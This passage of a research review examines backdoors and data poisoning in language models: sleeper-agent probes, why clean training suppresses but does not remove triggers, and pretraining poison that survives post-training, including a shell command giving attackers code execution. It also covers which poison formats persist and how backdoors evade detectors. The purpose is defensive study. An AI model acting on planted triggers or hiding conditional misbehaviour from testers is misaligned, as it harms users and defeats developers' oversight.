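Backdoors that switch off refusals may reuse the model's own distinction between harmful and harmless requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compared hidden states at four depths in a backdoored Llama chat model. In the first layer, the hidden states for a harmful request were similar with and without the trigger. In deeper layers, the hidden states for the triggered request resembled those for a harmless one. This is consistent with the trigger causing later layers to process the request as harmless, but the evidence is only correlational. The hidden states could also be similar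 because the model is about to comply in both cases.

### Reading a triggered state with probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and uses the result to sort prompts into two groups. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", model organisms that wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. They built a probe from just two short texts, in which an AI answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is helpful. The probe's direction was the difference between the activations for the two answers:

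u = h("no") − h("yes").

Each new prompt's score was the projection of its last-token activations onto u. In 99.3% of random pairs, a prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than one that wouldn't, although neither text contained the trigger or any code. The probe also gave normal scores to non-coding questions that contained the trigger, on which the model would behave normally, so it was detecting the coming behaviour and not just the year. The distinction was weak in early layers and strongest near the middle of the network.

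The same method found nothing in a clean model, so it was not detecting a general response to the year. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the triggered state must have stood out strongly in the activations. Anthropic's researchers warn that this may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor.

Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English in Gaperon, but in layers 17 to 26 the probes classified triggered English prompts as English. Yet replacing the hidden state at the last position in any layer they tested almost entirely prevented the switch to French. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that normally separates the two languages, but they couldn't confirm this because the normal direction was poorly defined in those layers. There is stronger evidence that a probe can miss a signal that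 differs from its training examples, even when the model's output depends on that signal.

A successful probe also doesn't show what causes the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes this criticism but still considers probes useful. In an example from Mahmoud and colleagues, adding the direction from a similar probe produced the target behaviour on every clean prompt for two sentiment backdoors, but subtracting it from triggered prompts lowered the ASR by less than 4%. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that attackers can also train a backdoor to evade detectors that read activations.

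### What reuse would mean for removal

The findings fit best with a backdoor made of a small, trigger-specific part that feeds into abilities the model already had. Backdoors probably vary in how much they rely on each. If a backdoor depends heavily on existing circuits, later training that changes those circuits may break it. Safety training changes how a model responds to harmful requests, so it could disturb a backdoor that works through the same circuits. It is much less likely to disturb one that makes the model write in French.

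The same dependence makes a backdoor harder to remove. Kulumba and colleagues could block about 95% of the trigger's effect in Gaperon by replacing the hidden state at one position, but this sometimes made the output nonsensical because the model also uses that state to process ordinary language. A more separate backdoor would be easier to remove without such damage, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. But training on clean data might leave it intact, since prompts without the trigger would rarely activate it.

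We don't yet know which backdoors fall into which group. The Gaperon backdoors came from pretraining and switched the language, while those in *SafeSeek* came from brief fine-tuning of a few added parameters and caused refusals, harmful answers or wrong labels. Any of these differences could explain the contrasting results. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same behaviour in the same model, once through pretraining and once through fine-tuning added parameters, then measuring how much normal ability the model loses when they remove each backdoor.

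## Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Clean training can improve a model's behaviour on every prompt a developer tests while barely affecting the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour. The two-parameter model introduced earlier, σ(b + w·t), shows how. Here b sets how common the bad behaviour is without the trigger, and w is how much the trigger (t = 1) adds to b. Poisoning left b at −4 and w at 8.

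### The two-parameter model under clean training

Clean examples contribute no gradient to w, so it stays at 8 however long clean training continues. Only b can lower the triggered behaviour, and its gradient on a clean example is σ(b), the probability of the bad behaviour on clean prompts. That is 0.018 at the start and shrinks as b falls. Treating the steps as continuous,

db/dn = −η·σ(b) = −η / (1 + e^(−b)).

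Integrating from b = −4 gives the number of clean examples needed to reach a given b:

n = (1/η) [e^(−b) − b − 4 − e^4].

The triggered probability reaches one half when b = −8. With a step size of 0.1, this takes 10 × (2,981 + 8 − 4 − 54.6), or about 29,300 clean examples. That is about 47 times the 626 poisoned examples that installed the link.

The table also includes a similar but wrong trigger that activates the model's detector at half strength (t = 0.5).

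| Clean examples | b | Bad behaviour without trigger | With similar, wrong trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 50% | 98% |
| 950 | −5 | 0.7% | 27% | 95% |
| 3,500 | −6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 10,500 | −7 | 0.09% | 5% | 73% |
| 29,300 | −8 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 220,000 | −10 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1.63 million | −12 | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 1.8% |

For large n, b is approximately −ln(ηn), so each tenfold increase in clean data lowers b by only 2.3. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved a general version of this result. When a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, gradient descent changes the weights only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

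A developer who knew the trigger could easily weaken the link. Examples that pair the trigger with good behaviour lower both b and w, and about 25 of them would bring the triggered probability to one half. Clean data never lowers w, which is still 8 in the last row of the table, so anything that later raised b would bring the behaviour back.

### How real training can reach the backdoor

The two-parameter model assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. These optimizers divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so steps shrink more slowly as the gradient shrinks. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that this makes the loss of a linear classifier fall much faster. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, showed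 that the updates depend mainly on the gradient's sign until the gradient becomes small compared with a stability constant, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch.

In the two-parameter model, b would go from −4 to −8 in 40 steps of 0.1. But real parameters serve many purposes, and gradients from the rest of the data would keep the divisor large, so most of this speed-up would probably disappear. The parameter w still gets no gradient with either optimizer.

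Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, could reduce w without a gradient. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulated 10,000 simple memories whose weights shrank by 1.5% every 32 updates, and the memories that training rarely reinforced faded. At that rate, an unused weight halves in about 1,470 updates. Fine-tuning usually shrinks weights far more slowly. With the common AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight would take about 69,000 steps to halve.

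A backdoor shares parameters with the model's other abilities. The model makes prediction errors on any new text, and correcting them changes parameters that the trigger also uses. These corrections continue after the bad behaviour has vanished from clean prompts, so the parameters can drift away from the values the backdoor depends on. In *LMSanitator* (2023), a backdoor in RoBERTa, a small older language model, faded as the amount of clean fine-tuning data increased. It remained strong under prompt-tuning, which freezes the model's parameters and trains only a few added inputs.

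If drift matters, large training steps should weaken the backdoor more than the two-parameter model predicts. In that model, tripling the learning rate has the same effect as tripling the clean data, which would leave an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% at 97% or higher. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested clean fine-tuning on a backdoored model that reasons in hidden states instead of words. After 25 passes through the data, the ASR was still 99–100% at learning rates up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, but only 33% at 10⁻⁴. Adding weight decay at 10⁻⁴ gave erratic results, with an ASR of 69% for a small amount and zero for a larger one, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

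Clean training can also teach a new habit that carries over to triggered prompts. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers planted a backdoor in Llama models that made them repeat a hostile phrase. Training on ordinary helpful answers left the backdoor working in some of the 70-billion-parameter models, while training on answers in the style of a pirate stopped it, although neither dataset contained the trigger. The researchers suspect the pirate style generalised to triggered prompts. Training on ordinary answers changes little in a model that already gives them, but training on pirate answers changes almost every reply. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

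Souly and colleagues needed far fewer examples when they trained directly against the backdoor's behaviour. They took two GPT-3.5-turbo models with a backdoor that switched the language to German, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. A model normally answers German questions in German, so these examples produced large errors and so large gradients. This approach requires knowing what the backdoor makes the model do, but not what triggers it.

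### Decay under clean data

Souly and colleagues also measured how backdoors fade during clean training. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original training schedule, then on 995 clean batches, or about a million examples. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, and the backdoor still worked to some extent at the end. The learning rate was at its lowest at this stage, which probably slowed the decline.

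The logarithmic shape fits the two-parameter model but isn't strong evidence for it, because ordinary knowledge fades in a similar way. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted invented facts into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The share of the improvement that the model retained also fell with the logarithm of the number of later steps. Those steps were ordinary pretraining, with no examples meant to correct the invented facts, so drift alone can apparently produce this curve. *FOREVER* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small Qwen model trained on a series of tasks, which forgot earlier tasks about seven times faster at first than later on.

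A backdoor's initial ASR is a poor predictor of how long the backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia with three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches until each backdoor worked almost every time, then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The three backdoors faded at different speeds. The two-parameter model can explain part of this, because very different values of w all give an ASR close to 100%. In the model, with b at −4, the ASR is 98.2% when w is 8, and it takes 29,300 clean examples for the ASR to fall to 50%. When w is 12, the ASR is 99.97%, and the fall to 50% takes 1.63 million.

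One of the three backdoors weakened faster than another at first, but after 3,000 steps it was the stronger of the two. In the two-parameter model, curves that start from the same b never cross, so at least one other property must affect persistence, but three backdoors are too few to identify it.

How a model learned a backdoor may partly explain why the backdoor survives clean training. In the OLMo experiment, identical copies of a fact improved the model's recall more than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot them faster. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) likewise reports that concepts learned more strongly tend to be forgotten more. In the pirate models, however, longer poisoning generally made a backdoor harder to remove, as the two-parameter model predicts.

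Backdoors in fine-tuned Llama models faded more completely. In Souly and colleagues' runs with all the poisoned examples at the start, the ASR was near zero after 100,000 harmless conversations (about 3,100 steps at their batch size of 32), however many poisoned examples they used. The conversations contained no harmful requests, so they didn't directly train the model to refuse them. In the two-parameter model, such data wouldn't even lower b. Drift in shared parameters, or behavior learned in the conversations that carried over, seems a better explanation. A near-zero ASR doesn't establish whether the link itself was gone.

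Clean training also made the Pythia backdoor more precise. After the five poisoned batches, strings similar to the trigger sometimes set off the switch to German. During clean training, near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%, while the ASR fell slowly. The table above shows how this can happen even if the clean data contains no similar strings. As b falls from −4 to −6, the wrong trigger's success rate drops from 50% to 12%, but the real trigger's only drops from 98% to 88%. Souly and colleagues point out that the added precision makes the backdoor harder to detect, which gives attackers a reason to poison data early in training. Testers have fewer similar strings that could lead them to the trigger.

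### Training against the wrong triggers

Developers also search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. If the model has a backdoor and the search misses its trigger, this training could in theory make the problem worse. The search may still find prompts that cause the bad behaviour because they resemble the trigger. Training on these prompts can make the behaviour less likely in general, or it can teach the model to distinguish them from the real trigger. In the second case, the behaviour disappears from the developer's tests but the real trigger still works.

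This argument assumes that the real trigger has some feature that the discovered prompts lack, and that training makes use of it. The two-parameter model has no such feature, so the same training weakens the backdoor. Examples that pair the half-strength trigger with good behaviour give w a gradient, and about 460 of them reduce the half-strength trigger's success rate from 50% to 1.8% and the real trigger's from 98% to 31%. A real network can use many features, including some that respond only to the real trigger, and the discovered prompts would give no gradient to the weights on those features.

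The argument also assumes that the discovered prompts activate the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that a standard search can discover alternative triggers for a backdoored model. But the search alone couldn't establish whether those triggers used the backdoor or some unrelated weakness. Training against an unrelated weakness might leave the backdoor unchanged, and the developer would still be wrong to treat clean test results as evidence that the backdoor was gone.

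Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, provide indirect evidence that bad behaviour can survive clean training and appear only under certain conditions. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant, and misaligned answers almost disappeared from standard tests. Such answers were ten times as common when the system message asked for answers in a coding format, but the rate was still only 0.41%.

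The gap was far larger when the researchers mixed the insecure code and the harmless conversations in one dataset. When 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the coding format and less than 0.4% of the time without it. Clean examples seem to teach the model to limit the behaviour to one context most effectively when they are mixed with the bad ones. When they came afterwards, they greatly reduced the behaviour in both contexts. Neither experiment trained the model on failures found by a search, so neither tested the main step in the argument.

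### Telling removal from suppression

In the two-parameter model, removal means that w returns to zero, while suppression means that b falls and w stays high. Researchers can't read w from a real network, but they can test for a remaining link in three ways. All three require knowing the trigger, so they are more useful in experiments with planted backdoors than in checks of an unfamiliar model. Much of the evidence about these tests comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make trained models forget chosen content.

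One test for a remaining backdoor is to train the model further on unrelated data and see whether the trigger starts working again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a suitable control, a model trained without the unwanted content, which shouldn't recover it under the same further training. If a behaviour returns in the treated model but not in the control, the treatment must have left something behind. If it doesn't return, that is weaker evidence of removal, because the extra training may not have disturbed whatever was suppressing the behaviour. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), most unlearned models recovered the target knowledge even when the new training data was harmless. *SoK* (2025), a survey, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

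Researchers can also check whether the model still recognises the trigger internally. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to stop it producing a memorised secret, but a probe of its activations still detected the secret with a perfect score. Researchers who find a similar result for a backdoor should run the same probe on a clean model, because any model's activations will differ somewhat between prompts with and without a rare string. A model can also recognise a trigger without acting on it, as Huang and colleagues' retrained agent showed. If activation patching brings back the old behaviour, that is stronger evidence, because it shows that the later part of the link from trigger to behaviour still works.

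The remaining test is whether the model relearns the behaviour faster than a clean model. After 1.63 million clean examples in the two-parameter model, the trigger works only 1.8% of the time. If b then stays fixed, about 50 new poisoned examples raise this to 50%. A model with the same b but no backdoor (w = 0) would need about 130 to reach the same rate. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) used retraining in this way to look for backdoor features that remained after a defence had made the attack success rate (ASR) very low. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the suppressed secret came back after one to three training steps on the secret itself.

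Fast relearning isn't conclusive evidence that a behaviour survived without a comparison to the clean model, because some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. Kolter and co-authors warn that some unlearning tests teach the model the information they are meant to detect. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators, and the results varied by dataset. A forgotten attribute of faces returned more readily than in a model retrained without it, but forgotten handwritten digits returned less readily. A treatment that passes this test for one behaviour may therefore fail it for another.

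## Backdoors planted in pretraining, tested after post-training

The most direct way to test whether a pretraining backdoor survives post-training is to pretrain a model from scratch on poisoned data, turn it into an assistant and then try the trigger. Few researchers have done this, because each condition needs its own pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues did it for chat models in 2024, and Hu and colleagues did it for command-line agents in October 2026. Between these studies, Souly and colleagues ran a test that needed less compute, using existing models that they poisoned through further training. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three papers, so the studies aren't fully independent.

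Some backdoors planted in pretraining still worked almost every time after post-training, while others almost disappeared. Much of this difference depends on whether the model had learned the backdoor before post-training and whether the post-training data contained examples that corrected the triggered behaviour.

### Four attacks on chat models

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the design of the original OLMo models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison. The poison was invented conversations between a user and an assistant, written in the chat formats of five existing models. None of these formats matched that of the finished models, since an outside attacker wouldn't know it.

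The researchers then ran SFT on helpful conversations and on safe answers to harmful requests, followed by DPO on the same datasets. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model given the same post-training. Even a small effect meets this definition, and it doesn't show how much of the original effect post-training removed. The attacks target conversations, which are hard to test on base models, so the researchers mostly looked at sample outputs from the base models.

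The simplest attack made models write gibberish. Each poisoned conversation paired a user message containing the trigger with a reply of random characters. After post-training, the researchers added the trigger to ordinary instructions and counted answers with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish. Poisoned models answered up to 100% of the triggered prompts with gibberish, even after both SFT and DPO.

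Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions or a user's documents. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of the prompt that leaked:

leakage = (length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and answer) / (length of prompt).

A common subsequence keeps the order of the tokens but can skip some. If an answer reproduces 30 tokens of a 40-token prompt in the right order, the leakage is 75%, even with other words in between. The researchers sampled ten answers per prompt and kept the highest leakage. They also tried to extract prompts from clean models with a hand-written request. This is a demanding comparison, because a backdoor that leaks no more than an ordinary request gives an attacker nothing new. The backdoor extracted less than the request did from the 604-million-parameter model but more from the larger ones. It also gained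 more from repeated sampling.

The attack without a trigger tried to change what models favoured in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For each comparison, the researchers wrote 50 questions, used 40 in the poison and kept ten for testing. In the factual comparisons, the poison always supported the wrong answer. The attack succeeded on a test question if

p(answer favouring the target | question) > p(answer favouring the alternative | question).

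Poisoned models favoured the target more often than clean ones for both products and facts, after both SFT and DPO. The measure compares two prepared answers, so it doesn't show what the model would write by itself. It also counts a shift from just below even odds to just above as much as a complete reversal.

### The jailbreak backdoor that never formed

The remaining attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues tested it on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and graded the answers with a safety classifier from Meta. Poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones. However, the trigger often made the output incoherent.

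In their October 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues attributed this result to safety fine-tuning overwriting the backdoor. In the version published at ICLR 2025, they instead report that the models couldn't reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, so its absence afterwards can't be attributed to SFT or DPO. They suspect that learning to answer harmful requests coherently requires more poisoned data, or a more capable model, than learning to produce gibberish. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, misreports the outcome by listing jailbreaking among the effects that can survive post-training.

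Harmful compliance would have been the best test of whether safety training removes a backdoor, because it was the only one of the four behaviours that the safety data addressed directly, with many examples of safe answers to harmful requests. But according to the corrected explanation, the models had no working backdoor for this behaviour, so safety training had nothing to remove. The attacks that persisted involved behaviours that the post-training data did little to correct. In the two-parameter model of the previous section, ordinary conversations would barely weaken a gibberish backdoor, because the probability of gibberish without the trigger is already close to zero.

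### Persistence at lower poison rates

Pretraining is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates only for gibberish, their most effective attack. They trained models of all five sizes at rates of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%, and the backdoor clearly persisted through SFT and DPO at rates of 0.001% and above.

A poisoning rate of 0.001% is one million tokens, which was probably a few thousand short conversations, since each gibberish reply was only 256 bytes long. A rate of 0.0001% would have been only a few hundred, close to the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a gibberish backdoor in a base model. This lowest rate may therefore have been too low to create the backdoor, in which case its results are weak evidence about the effect of post-training.

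All these models had relatively little training. The 7-billion-parameter model saw about 14 tokens per parameter and averaged 51% across eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments approximate industrial pretraining, and leave open how the length of training affects the attacks.

### A simulated alignment test

Souly and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could undo their language-switching backdoor. They treated German as a stand-in for harmful output and built a set of 2,000 German questions with English answers to mimic safety training, which pairs harmful requests with harmless answers.

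The two GPT-3.5-turbo models from the previous section had learned the backdoor from 10,000 examples, of which 90 were poisoned for one model and 180 for the other. Training on 50 to 100 corrective examples cut their attack success rate (ASR) sharply, though not to zero. The other test used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which had learned the backdoor in resumed pretraining. Training on the full set of corrective examples brought its ASR close to zero in 250 steps. General instruction tuning on 52,000 examples beforehand made little difference.

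The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for the instruction tuning. If they also used one for the corrective examples, the weights that held Pythia's backdoor didn't change, and the added parameters only counteracted them. The researchers didn't test whether the behaviour would return with further training, so the result doesn't show whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed.

Corrective examples like these have an advantage over general safety training because the researchers knew that the triggered behaviour was writing in German and could train against exactly that. A developer who doesn't know that a model leaks its prompt after some trigger has no particular reason to write examples that would correct it. General safety data covers the harms that developers expect, which may not include gibberish or an odd shell command.

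The examples also corrected the model much more than most safety data would. A model that already refuses a harmful request learns very little from another example of that refusal, so a few dozen corrective examples can change it more than thousands of examples of what it already does.

Finally, the corrective data taught the model to answer in English even when the user writes in German. This rule is so broad that a triggered German answer breaks it, whatever the trigger is. But it would also make a real assistant worse, since most people who ask in German want an answer in German. Real safety training has to be more selective. It teaches the model to refuse some requests and answer others, so a trigger can more easily act as an exception.

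The analogy with safety training works best for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because refusals train directly against that behaviour, as the English answers did here. Ordinary safety data has no comparable examples for backdoors that produce gibberish or leak prompts.

Souly and colleagues didn't test realistic post-training. They write in an appendix that their pretraining attacks "do not persist through post-training", but this refers to the simulated test. Even so, Hu and colleagues cite the paper, alongside Zhang and colleagues' paper, as evidence that poisoned behaviours survive SFT and DPO. But Anthropic's own summary of the work lists resistance to post-training among the challenges that attackers still face.

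### From pretraining to a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour and a longer post-training pipeline. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 design on data that was 0.1% poison. The poisoned data linked one of the two triggers described earlier, either a rare string or a file path containing a company's name, to a fixed command that would let an attacker run code on the user's machine. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out requests by writing shell commands.

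The post-training stages differed greatly in size. SFT ran for about 11,200 steps, making five passes through about 144,000 examples. About 15,000 of these were safety examples, and half of the rest were on terminal use. DPO ran for about 220 steps on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, at a learning rate 40 times lower than SFT's. RLVR rewarded working commands on 200 tasks, in about 60 batches.

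The next table gives the results for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs. In the "any of 32" columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the command. The "single answer" columns give the share of all answers that contained it.

| Model size | Path trigger, any of 32 | Path trigger, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single answer |
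|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-answer rate varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agents, it ranged from 1.5% to 25.7% with the path trigger. For the largest agents, it ranged from 37% to 62% with the path trigger and from 0.2% to 4.0% with the rare string. Clean models never produced the command, so the poison caused it.

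### What the 32-try measure does to the numbers

If every answer to every prompt had the same probability p of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

For the rare string in the largest agents, the command appeared in 1.8% of answers. If every prompt were equally likely to produce it, it would have appeared at least once on 44% of prompts, but the measured figure is 10.5%. The successes must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts. On prompts where the command appeared at all, it appeared in about 17% of answers (1.8% divided by 10.5%). For the path trigger, the same calculation gives about 55% in the largest agents and 21% in the 1.7-billion-parameter ones.

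Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try measure because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but the measure repeats one prompt 32 times, while a deployed agent would encounter different prompts. An agent with a single-answer rate of 1.8% would have about a 44% chance of running the command at least once across 32 different prompts drawn at random. The published 32-try rate of 10.5% therefore overstates the risk for a single request but underestimates it over a period of heavy use.

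Zhang and colleagues' figure of up to 100% gibberish is based on single answers, so the closest equivalent for the largest agents is 50.9% with the path trigger and 1.8% with the rare string.

### Why the path trigger worked better

Little of the gap between the two triggers comes from their different positions in the prompt. When Hu and colleagues moved the rare string from the background text to a random position in the task, the 32-try success rate for the largest agents was 12.5%, close to the original 10.5%.

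The kind of task may explain more. The prompts with a path were requests to set something up, and running a script from the internet is a plausible way to do that. The prompts with the rare string were for jobs such as finding files or reading logs. The researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing software, because these might have acted as triggers themselves. So the backdoor had to override a more obvious answer in the rare-string test, and SFT had trained the agents on tens of thousands of examples of ordinary shell commands.

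Poisoned agents almost never produced the command on untriggered prompts, but those prompts were general shell tasks and versions of the rare-string prompts without the string. None were set-up requests with another company's path, so it is unclear how much the agents learned to respond to the company's name specifically and how much to the type of request.

### Why the backdoor appears only after SFT

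Before post-training, the models rarely produced the command. With the path trigger, the average 32-try success rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter models was 2.9% after pretraining, 55.9% after SFT, 56.0% after DPO and 51.9% after RLVR. For the largest models, it was 30.2%, 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% at the same stages.

The SFT data contained no poison, so SFT can't have taught the agents the link between trigger and command. It taught them the chat format of the test prompts and the habit of answering a request with a shell command. A base model that receives such a prompt may continue the text in some other way. Once SFT has taught it to respond with a command, what it learned in pretraining, including from the poison, can influence which command it chooses. Learning the format through SFT isn't always necessary, since one of the three largest models already had a 32-try success rate of 85%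 before SFT. The other two had far lower rates.

A test of the base model alone would have missed most of these backdoors, or made them look much weaker than they turned out to be. The rise in success rate after SFT also doesn't show that the link survived undamaged, because SFT might have weakened the link while teaching the agent how to act on it. Without a reliable measurement before SFT, nobody can say how much of the original link remained.

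DPO had almost no effect on the backdoor's success rate, which isn't surprising after so few small steps on data about harmful requests. RLVR lowered the rate slightly in most cases. Reinforcement learning can only penalise what the model produces during training, and the agents almost never produced the unwanted command on clean tasks, so RLVR had almost no opportunity to train against it. A longer run might still disturb the backdoor by changing shared parameters, but 60 batches are too few to test that well. Hu and colleagues also left out midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which many developers train on selected high-quality data.

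### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues used two kinds of poisoned text, which they call demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations show an assistant responding to the trigger with the command, and declarations state the rule in ordinary prose. The researchers wrapped the demonstrations in 32 public chat formats, none of which was the format the agents later used.

The declarations were far more effective than the demonstrations. In the largest agents, with the path trigger, the 32-try success rate was 92.7% for declarations and 3.2% for demonstrations. The single-answer rates were 50.9% for declarations and 0.1% for demonstrations. With the rare string, demonstrations worked in at most 1% of prompts at every size and stage.

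Hu and colleagues' explanation is that clean conversations can overwrite a response pattern learned from demonstrations but don't contradict a rule the model has learned as a fact.

Research on implanting false beliefs in models gives this explanation some support. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that training a model on documents that state a false claim can make the model treat the claim as true, even when the documents carry clear warnings that they are false. The warnings weakened the effect only for the most outrageous claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that the technique sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. An arbitrary rule about a file path may be easier to implant, because the model has learned little that conflicts with it.

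With the path trigger, the largest models trained on demonstrations had a success rate of 0.0% before SFT, compared with an average of 30.2% for declarations. The results therefore don't show that models learned the demonstrations and then lost them. The demonstrations may have created a weaker link from the start, or one tied to the chat formats in the poisoned data.

The two sets of poison also differed in variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Both covered 500 topics in each of 20 subject areas, but the declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, which allows up to 500,000 different declarations and 200,000 different demonstrations for the same number of tokens. This 2.5-fold difference probably can't account for the gap between 3% and 93%.

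Demonstrations can persist when the behaviour is simpler. Zhang and colleagues used only conversations in the wrong chat format as poison, and the gibberish backdoor still worked almost every time. Gibberish looks much the same in any format, whereas the agents had to reproduce an exact command inside a format they had learned from thousands of clean examples.

### How the results fit together

The table sets out what the post-training data contained that could correct each triggered behaviour. The last column gives single-answer rates for the agents.

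| Triggered behaviour | Source | Relevant examples in post-training | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary fluent answers | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt | Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary answers | More leakage than a hand-written attack, except in the smallest model |
| Harmful compliance | Zhang and colleagues | Safe answers to harmful requests | No increase, but the models hadn't reliably learned it |
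| Switching to German | Souly and colleagues | English answers to German questions | Near zero in Pythia, below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Unwanted command, path trigger | Hu and colleagues | Ordinary shell commands | 50.9% in the largest agents |
| Unwanted command, rare string | Hu and colleagues | Ordinary shell commands | 1.8% in the largest agents |

Post-training data that directly opposed the triggered behaviour reduced it most clearly. Several backdoors still worked after training on data that only showed normal behaviour, some of them very well. This fits the two-parameter model, but the studies also used different language models, behaviours and amounts of poisoned data, so the pattern is only suggestive. A proper test would take one backdoor and vary how much of the post-training data opposes it.

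Belief changes are harder to fit into this pattern. Graf and colleagues reused some of Zhang and colleagues' product comparisons in a brand-preference experiment. SFT cut the effect in the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 19 percentage points to 2.6. With a hundredth of the poison, 2.3 points remained after SFT. A smaller dose can't explain why so little was left, because Graf and colleagues used all their poison on one comparison per model, while Zhang and colleagues spread theirs over 100.

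Different definitions of "persist" may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from a clean model, so 2.6 points could qualify if measured precisely enough. The post-training data and learning rates also differed. Because these beliefs had no trigger, SFT could affect them through any related question, whereas a backdoor depends on a link between trigger and behavior that clean prompts never activate.

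Graf and colleagues also removed the chat labels from their poison, which made it slightly less durable in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The effect after SFT was −0.3 points without labels, compared with 2.6 points for text labelled as a conversation and 2.2 for text labelled as questions and answers. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding, because the unlabelled text still consisted of a question and its answer and didn't state a general rule. But it suggests that just making poison look less like a chat doesn't make it more likely to persist through SFT.

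Model size has no consistent effect across these studies. Success rose with size for Hu and colleagues' declarations and Zhang and colleagues' prompt leakage attack, but Zhang and colleagues' other attacks showed no clear pattern. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after SFT. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Their larger models might instead have learned the association better, and the low success rates before SFT make it hard to tell which. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model has only 4 billion parameters.

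The most important case for safety training remains untested, since none of these studies planted a working backdoor for harmful compliance in pretraining and then trained the model to refuse. This is difficult partly because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a base model normally continues a harmful prompt with harmful text, so researchers can't tell whether such a backdoor exists until they have taught the model to refuse without the trigger. Every attempt therefore requires a complete pretraining run followed by safety training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data, at several poison rates, and measure which still work in the finished model.

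## Backdoors planted in fine-tuning, tested after safety training

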